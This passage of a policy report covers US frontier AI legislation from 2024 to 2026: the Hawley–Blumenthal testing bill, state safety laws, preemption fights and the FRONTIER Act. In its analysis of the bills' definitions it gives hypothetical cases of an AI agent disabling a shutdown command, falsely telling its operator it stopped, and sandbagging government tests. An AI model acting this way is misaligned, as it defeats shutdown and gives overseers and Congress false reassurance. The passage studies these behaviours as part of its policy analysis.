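Romney had told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses". He was retiring from the Senate when he introduced the bill, 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. He said he hoped it would be a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration. The Center for AI Policy praised the bill but acknowledged that it had come too late to pass. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after its introduction.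 On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order from which the senators had taken their threshold. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) was still telling the administration, in a Senate letter, that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

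## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill for mandatory government testing

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to the government for testing. Their 2023 framework had called for licenses, but they now proposed to gather evidence first and let Congress decide later whether to require licenses. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight".

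Requiring testing before licensing made sense because a licensing law needs a standard that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and Amodei had warned Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 that the science of testing could not yet provide one. A testing law can take effect without a standard and help develop it. But companies can keep releasing models, including dangerous ones, while the government is still learning.

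### How the program would work

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, provide whatever the program needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. With the weights, government testers could run the model on their own computers and find out what someone could do with a stolen copy. Under Romney's bill, developers would have run the evaluation themselves.

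The testers would include red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. They would try to "jailbreak" each model, which means finding prompts that make it ignore its safety training. Independent assessors would also test the models where feasible. Much of this work would be classified, but each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

No one could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Romney's bill had made that figure the maximum and included prison terms, which S. 2938 does not. Biometric Update considers the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies, which is doubtful at the minimum rate of $365 million a year. By Russell's figures, investors were putting roughly that much into AI startups each day in 2023. But the bill sets no upper limit, so a company could not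 count on paying the minimum.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. If the department took all 90 days to set up the program, it would have nine months to test the models and write the plan. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. It would also include advice on whether Congress should create a new agency. The Secretary would update the plan every year while the program lasted. The program would expire seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

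If the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Congress would have had the government's own test results for the debate that autumn.

The Energy Department has some of the necessary equipment and staff. Its Lawrence Livermore laboratory helped build a platform where utilities and other energy companies can upload AI models and attack them to find weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Testing every frontier model for deception and weapons risks would be a much larger job. The bill provides no new money for it, whereas Romney's bill authorized $50 million for a smaller task.

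A House bill, the ATOMIC Act from Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California), would also have the department set up a seven-year testing program, but only for nuclear risks. It would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and scheming

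S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. It can work on its own for long periods, in open-ended settings, toward broad objectives. It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks. And it could change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

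A system could therefore outperform every scientist and still fall outside the definition, if it could not alter itself and nobody could easily give it that ability. Because the definition includes systems that could easily be given the ability, a developer could not avoid it just by switching the feature off. The exact boundary matters little in this bill, which would not restrict superintelligence, because the definition only determines what the department must study. The later bill to ban superintelligence uses a different definition to determine what companies may build.

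The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much looser. It lists seven kinds of behavior, any one of which is enough:

- acting contrary to instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules that people have set;
- altering rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operating beyond the intended scope;
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
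- otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Under the bill, an AI system's mistake can count as a loss-of-control scenario even if anyone can fix it. Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to book meetings only between nine and five, but the assistant confuses two time zones and books one for seven in the morning. Deleting the meeting would fix the mistake, but it still meets the bill's definition because the assistant acted contrary to its instructions and deviated from a rule.

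If an operator orders an AI agent to stop in the middle of a long task, and the agent disables the stop command and carries on, it has subverted a shutdown mechanism and altered a safety constraint without permission. Bengio and Russell described this danger to senators in 2023, yet the bill puts it in the same category as the early meeting. Only the last of the seven items mentions harm. Because that item begins with "otherwise", a court might read the harm condition into the other six, but the wording does not require it.

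If the agent also told its operator that it had stopped, it would be scheming, which the bill defines as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators". One example in the bill is a system that hides its capabilities. Such a system could undermine the strategy of testing first by deliberately doing badly on the government's tests, which would give Congress false reassurance.

The program would have to measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines loss of control so broadly that small mistakes, such as misreading a time zone, would count. Every model makes such mistakes, so the likelihood would be close to 100 percent for all of them. The department would have to sort incidents by severity to learn anything useful, and the bill does not require this. The definition would do more damage if Congress later copied it into a licensing law, because no model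 could pass. Under a testing law, nobody would be fined for a small mistake, and records of small failures might help testers predict large ones.

### Existential threats and nationalization

Romney's bill dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks, but S. 2938 would also direct the program to help Congress determine whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity", escape human control or reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not authorize the government to take ownership of AI companies or their models. Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

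The senators did not publicize this part of the bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal of threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned extinction or superintelligence. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes their economic concerns, so a small program would have to study both labor market effects and the risk of human extinction.

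Supporters worried about extinction noticed the reference to nationalization. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. The post points out that a superintelligence built abroad would threaten Americans as much as one built at home. It recommends that the permanent plan explain how the government could be sure that other countries were preventing or managing the danger, most likely through agreements that each side could verify.

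### A test that no model can fail

Under the bill, a developer may deploy a model if it has participated in the program and supplied the materials requested, whatever the tests show. A company could lawfully release a model the day after receiving a report that the model readily helped testers design a biological weapon. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the fine as applying to each day a product operates without "government clearance", but the bill does not provide for clearance.

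The bill never explains what counts as participating, which could also lead to over-regulation. Romney's bill gave officials 90 days to review a model and let developers appeal. S. 2938 sets no deadline for testing a model and provides no appeal. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more data or more tests, and the developer would risk at least $1 million a day by releasing it in the meantime.

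Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, concedes that the bill would not let the department regulate developers. He still calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would have to supply information or pay a penalty. He expects it to grow into active regulation and notes that nothing in the text forbids this. An agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, so the lack of a prohibition would not by itself give the department the power to license developers. But officials could gain much of the same leverage by deciding when a developer has complied.

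Coyle also objects that the bill would not stop the department from sharing what it collected, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The ATOMIC Act, by contrast, includes protections for trade secrets and other proprietary information. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for trade secrets and classified material would probably protect a model's weights from a public request. Theft is a bigger worry, because the program might hold copies of every leading American model and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

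The bill's definition of a developer also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, but it does not specify how much modification is substantial. A startup or university that adapted a large open model could therefore owe the same duties as the company that trained it and face the same minimum fine.

Supporters can reply that the burden on most developers would be light, since they would only have to disclose information and cooperate with tests. The sponsors contrasted their bill with proposals for "a hands-off approach to AI," as quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). MIRI's post values the program mainly as a foundation that would train government experts, give Congress regular reports, and establish that the government can impose burdens on AI development when necessary. This defense is reasonable if Congress acts on the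 first plan. Otherwise, the government would spend up to seven years documenting the risks in increasing detail without gaining any new power to stop a model.

### What the program would miss

As in Romney's bill, the ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives access to someone outside its custody. MIRI's post identifies this as a gap, because a superintelligence could be dangerous even before its developer used it internally. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, ARI and other advocacy groups made a similar point in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

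The bill would give the department some power over models that companies have not released. Its definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a training run above the threshold, and developers would have to supply information on request whether or not they had released the model. Officials who knew about an unreleased model could therefore ask for its weights, though the company might argue that a research model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the definition requires. The larger problem is that officials might not know the model exists, because the bill would not require a company to tell the department that it had trained a new one.

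The bill also would not require companies to report accidents. This is an odd omission from a bill meant to gather evidence, since real incidents can expose dangers that testers did not think to look for. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has cautioned that testing before release is important "but it is not enough" and has urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting, according to Biometric Update.

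The compute threshold would also be hard to change, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the Secretary proposed. This protects companies from the department expanding its own powers, but it also makes the program slow to adapt. If efficiency improved at the rate MIRI cited to the Romney group, by the end of the program's seven years a developer could match a model at the threshold with less than a thousandth of the computation. The department could not require that developer to take part.

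### Still waiting for a vote

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a member of the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, unless opposition from the AI industry stopped it. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill only as introduced.

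By then the administration was working on a voluntary alternative. In August the White House gave some technology companies an outline of a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the details, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). More than two dozen advocates asked it to publish them. S. 2938 would also keep many test results classified, but it would require the government to report its findings to Congress.

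Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September with a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election.

At a hearing on September 30, Blumenthal dismissed the companies' "morally binding" safety pledge to the White House because a company could decide that it was no longer bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Hawley concentrated on making companies pay for the damage their products cause. Although his bill with Blumenthal would have the government investigate existential threats, he said he did not know whether AI posed one, and he complained of "all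 of this talk about the end of the world" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). By the next day he had introduced a liability bill with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

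## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first state law written specifically for frontier models on September 29, 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. Congress had nearly blocked such laws three months earlier. Fear of over-regulation drove that attempt and later ones, in which the White House and Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had adopted any safety rules of its own.

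### A moratorium in the budget bill

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The committee put it in the Republican budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority under reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the usual need for 60 votes to end debate. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

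IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that shortly before the vote, House Republicans exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. A state could still have prosecuted someone under a criminal law about AI, but it could not have collected a civil fine from a developer that failed to publish a safety plan, as California's law allows.

Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state laws has little to do with federal spending. Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional grants from a federal program that extends broadband to places without it, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this once the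 committee made clear that not all of the program's $42 billion was at stake. Reason put the amount that states could lose at $500 million in new funding.

The Institute for Law & AI doubted that the text was really a funding condition. Under the text, no eligible state "may enforce" a law regulating AI models, which reads like a flat prohibition. The institute thought private parties could probably enforce the provision in court, so a company facing a state penalty might have been able to block the penalty even if the federal government withheld no money.

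### The 99–1 vote

The broadband condition made the moratorium less popular with some Republican senators. Axios (2025) reported that they valued their own states' AI rules and disliked putting internet grants at risk. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. They objected that Congress was taking power from the states without a proper public debate.

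Marsha Blackburn objected to the moratorium because she wanted to protect state laws on recording artists, whose industry is important in Tennessee, and on children's online safety. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and for privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

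Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) voted to keep it. MeriTalk reported that Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed and left him without enough support. Opposition to preemption was therefore weaker than the vote suggests. Blackburn had not ruled out a federal law that displaced state rules, provided it also protected the people those rules covered.

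The technology industry was also divided. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium while most AI companies were trying to stay close to the administration. White House officials resented the lobbying and complained about the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff.

### What the state laws require

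The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is mainly about disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The bills from Romney's group and from Hawley and Blumenthal largely missed these risks.

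New York and Illinois adopted the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The table is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
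| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Status on December 6, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed; registration starts January 1, 2027, safety plans in 2028 |

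New York's law was stricter when it left the legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the law lost an audit requirement during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

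Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Most of the technology lobby opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must be able to see unredacted documents, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

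All three laws share a weakness: they let developers write their own plans and then punish them for breaking their promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Publication discourages this, because employees, customers and rivals can see when a plan is vague, and a company that weakens its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold, while S. 2938 would charge at least that much per day. None of the three laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate without a current registration, but to register, developers provide ownership and contact details, not safety information.

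The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

### The defense bill and the executive order

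Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Cruz, meanwhile, insisted that his moratorium was "not at all dead". That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, but negotiators left it out of the text they released in December. The administration had now failed twice in 2025 to get preemption into a larger bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes.

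Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order did not cancel any state law. It gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
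- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

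The broadband provision revived much of the pressure on states that the Senate had rejected in July. Trump's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The FTC's argument would not apply to SB 53, because a developer can publish a safety plan without changing its model's outputs. The FCC standard threatened the safety laws more directly, since they mostly require disclosure. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information.

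Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to the FCC's involvement.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce list and both commissions' work had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement, almost four months after its deadline for a final one. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC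 complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The replacement gave the administration much of what it wanted in Colorado, but left open whether the federal government could have forced the change.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the administration sent Congress the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is not binding. It proposes that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general powers to protect children and consumers, decide where data centers go and control their own use of AI.

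States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which would probably end the core duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. They also could not penalize developers when a third party used their models unlawfully. If Congress took that second limit literally, a state might be unable to punish a developer whose customer used its model to build a weapon, even if the developer had ignored an obvious danger.

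The framework offers little to replace those laws. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and relies on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what frontier models can do and plan how to address any concerns. It does not recommend requiring developers to test models, publish safety plans or report accidents.

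House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once. Representative Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, told AP that a federal law based on the framework could remove parts of a Texas AI law that Republicans and Democrats had both supported. The Texas law prohibits, among other things, developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

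Republican leaders next considered attaching preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This was a sensible way to approach Blackburn, who in 2025 had named one such bill as a condition for preemption. She called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the discussion. But by the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed any form of preemption.

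### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that a frontier model is available in every state as soon as a company puts it online. A developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote on it. Even some opponents of broad preemption accept part of this argument. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who objected to a three-year freeze, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

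Trump's order also predicted a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". So far, the frontier safety laws do not fit that description well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them an "emerging patchwork". Both are partly right, but the laws differ mostly in strictness. A company that reports an incident to each state within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. A real conflict would arise if one state required what another prohibited. CCIA's Matt Schruers gives age verification as an example, and he also worries that states will define AI products differently. Even without a direct conflict, the burden could become serious if 20 more states each added their own requirement, as Illinois did with audits.

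Concern for small companies is a weaker argument against these particular laws. A startup that has not trained a model above the compute threshold has no duties under them. A startup that has trained one but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic information and report serious incidents. California's civil penalties, however, apply only to large developers. The concern makes more sense for laws on hiring or consumer services, which can apply to ordinary businesses that use AI.

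There is little public evidence of what compliance costs. Trump's order gives no figure, and Schruers warned of heavy costs for small firms without giving one. CCIA's count of state AI bills doesn't measure cost. Legislators in California and New York found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the additional cost of writing one is modest. That finding doesn't show what audits, quarterly reports or lawyers in several states would cost. Butler claims in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. That may be right, but compliance could still cost a company more than the rule is worth.

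The administration's other main concern is China. Trump argued in the order that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. Delaying every new model by months could matter a great deal in that race, but the three state laws contain no waiting period, and a company may publish its report on the day it releases the model. The laws also require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, which is useful against China, whose government has been accused of stealing trade secrets.

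### What would be left without the states

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules for ten years without creating a federal standard. If Congress had then failed to agree on one, as it has since 2022, no American government could have required a developer to publish a safety plan until 2035. Preemption is much easier to defend when the same bill creates a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, tries to do this, and it would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the moratorium would have.

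The state laws already allow for a federal replacement. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state's emergency office accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system. Illinois would let companies comply with its whole act by following an equivalent federal law, provided that law also required independent audits. California and Illinois also use preemption, barring cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Both states wrote a statewide rule first, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws without a federal rule to replace them.

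States can also try rules before Congress imposes them on the whole country. Colorado abandoned much of its 2024 law after finding it too difficult to defend or apply, and if the law was a mistake, it affected only one state. Illinois's audit rule will show whether there are enough qualified auditors and what they charge. But such experiments measure costs better than benefits. If Illinois went ten years without a catastrophe, that would not prove that audits prevent them, because there might have been none anyway.

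California's emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents on January 1, 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These reports will give Congress some evidence that it would not have had under the moratorium, although they may be short because the laws define an incident narrowly.

Delay works against supporters of preemption. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets," Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Since then, the number of states with AI laws to defend has grown. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

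## The FRONTIER Act: audits, outside verification and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace many state safety laws with federal duties for frontier developers. The White House framework of March 2026 would have displaced many of the same laws and put little in their place. Under the Act, the largest companies would have to hire government-licensed private organizations to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend a dangerous model.

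### From draft to bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce as well as frontier models. Broadband Breakfast reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

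Most of the early criticism concerned that freeze. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest U.S. labor federation, said it was "not acceptable" to restrict states, and ARI's president called doing so "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Trahan's office responded in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state laws into national standards. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

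Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. But the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft, split it among several bills, and introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The new text narrowed the preemption of state laws to three subjects. It also removed the draft's three-year limit on both preemption and the federal duties, so both would be permanent.

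The draft put the Commerce Department's AI testing center in charge and authorized $300 million for it over three years. The bill instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, and authorizes no money for the office. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could fund the office through its annual spending bills, but the office would have only six months to write the rules that most of the system depends on.

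### What counts as catastrophic

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to a disaster, and it sets no minimum probability. The work can be development, storage, use or deployment, so a model that nobody outside the company has used can still meet this definition.

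The model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
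- acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or a user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military operations. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model's contribution was not material.

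Another exclusion covers information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but another company's general-purpose AI model does not count as a source. That is stricter than Romney's bill, which would have compared a frontier model with what people could do using smaller ones. However, the weapons clause weakens the rule by separately requiring that the help be "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that anything a free, downloadable model provides is already public.

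The bill puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same legal class as an event that kills everyone, and both would trigger the same reports, audits and emergency powers. Verifiers would have to consider how large each possible disaster might be, but the bill does not require a separate estimate for extinction. A verifier could therefore concentrate on smaller disasters, which are more likely and easier to study, and neglect the worst ones.

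The single-incident rule would be hard to apply to automated crime because the bill does not define an incident. Suppose an AI agent steals $2,000 from each of a million bank accounts over several months, for a total of $2 billion. The loss is twice the threshold if a court treats the whole campaign as one incident, but each loss is far below it if the court treats every theft separately.

Harm from a cause outside the list does not count, however many people die. If a model taught a terrorist to build an ordinary bomb that killed 200 people, the attack would not count because ordinary bombs are not among the listed weapons. If an AI system running a railway misread a signal and 60 passengers died, the system would not have committed murder, which generally requires intent or something close to it. These omissions keep the new office out of ordinary policing and product safety, where other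 laws apply. More seriously, a model under close human direction could help a small group seize a government, with permanent consequences, without doing anything on the list.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill divides developers into tiers by the size of their business, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

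| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo yearly audits; register; report on the risks of internal use |
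| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold. Over the past three years, it has taken in $6 billion and spent $8 billion on AI development. It meets the revenue test for the top tier but not the spending test, so it is a large developer. It must publish a framework and pay for audits, but it does not need a licensed verifier. If its spending over the previous 36 months reaches $10 billion, it moves to the top tier on the first day of the next month. Once the verification system is running, it would have 90 days to hire a verifier.

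Basing the tiers on spending as well as revenue protects small companies. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin (R-Florida), a cosponsor, saying that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. But because a developer must meet both tests, one of those companies could stay in the lowest tier. For example, an independent laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors and spend most of it trying to build superintelligence while earning less than $50 million in revenue. It would need no safety framework, audit or verifier, and if it never released a model, it would not have to publish a report on one either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against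 it.

Officials may raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. This rule is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions for reviewing the thresholds. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and choose the levels that best cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but an official who concluded that it should be lower would have to ask Congress to change the law.

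### Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have a year after the bill became law to publish its framework. The framework would have to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights from theft, responds to accidents and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would then have to follow the framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to it.

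The state laws let each company decide how much to promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so a company could not satisfy the law with vague commitments. How strong that protection is would depend on the requirements, because the bill lists the topics they must address but sets no required level of safety.

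An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. The rules on auditors' independence and access to records resemble those in Illinois, although the company could let auditors read sensitive material only on its premises and forbid them to copy it. The company would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

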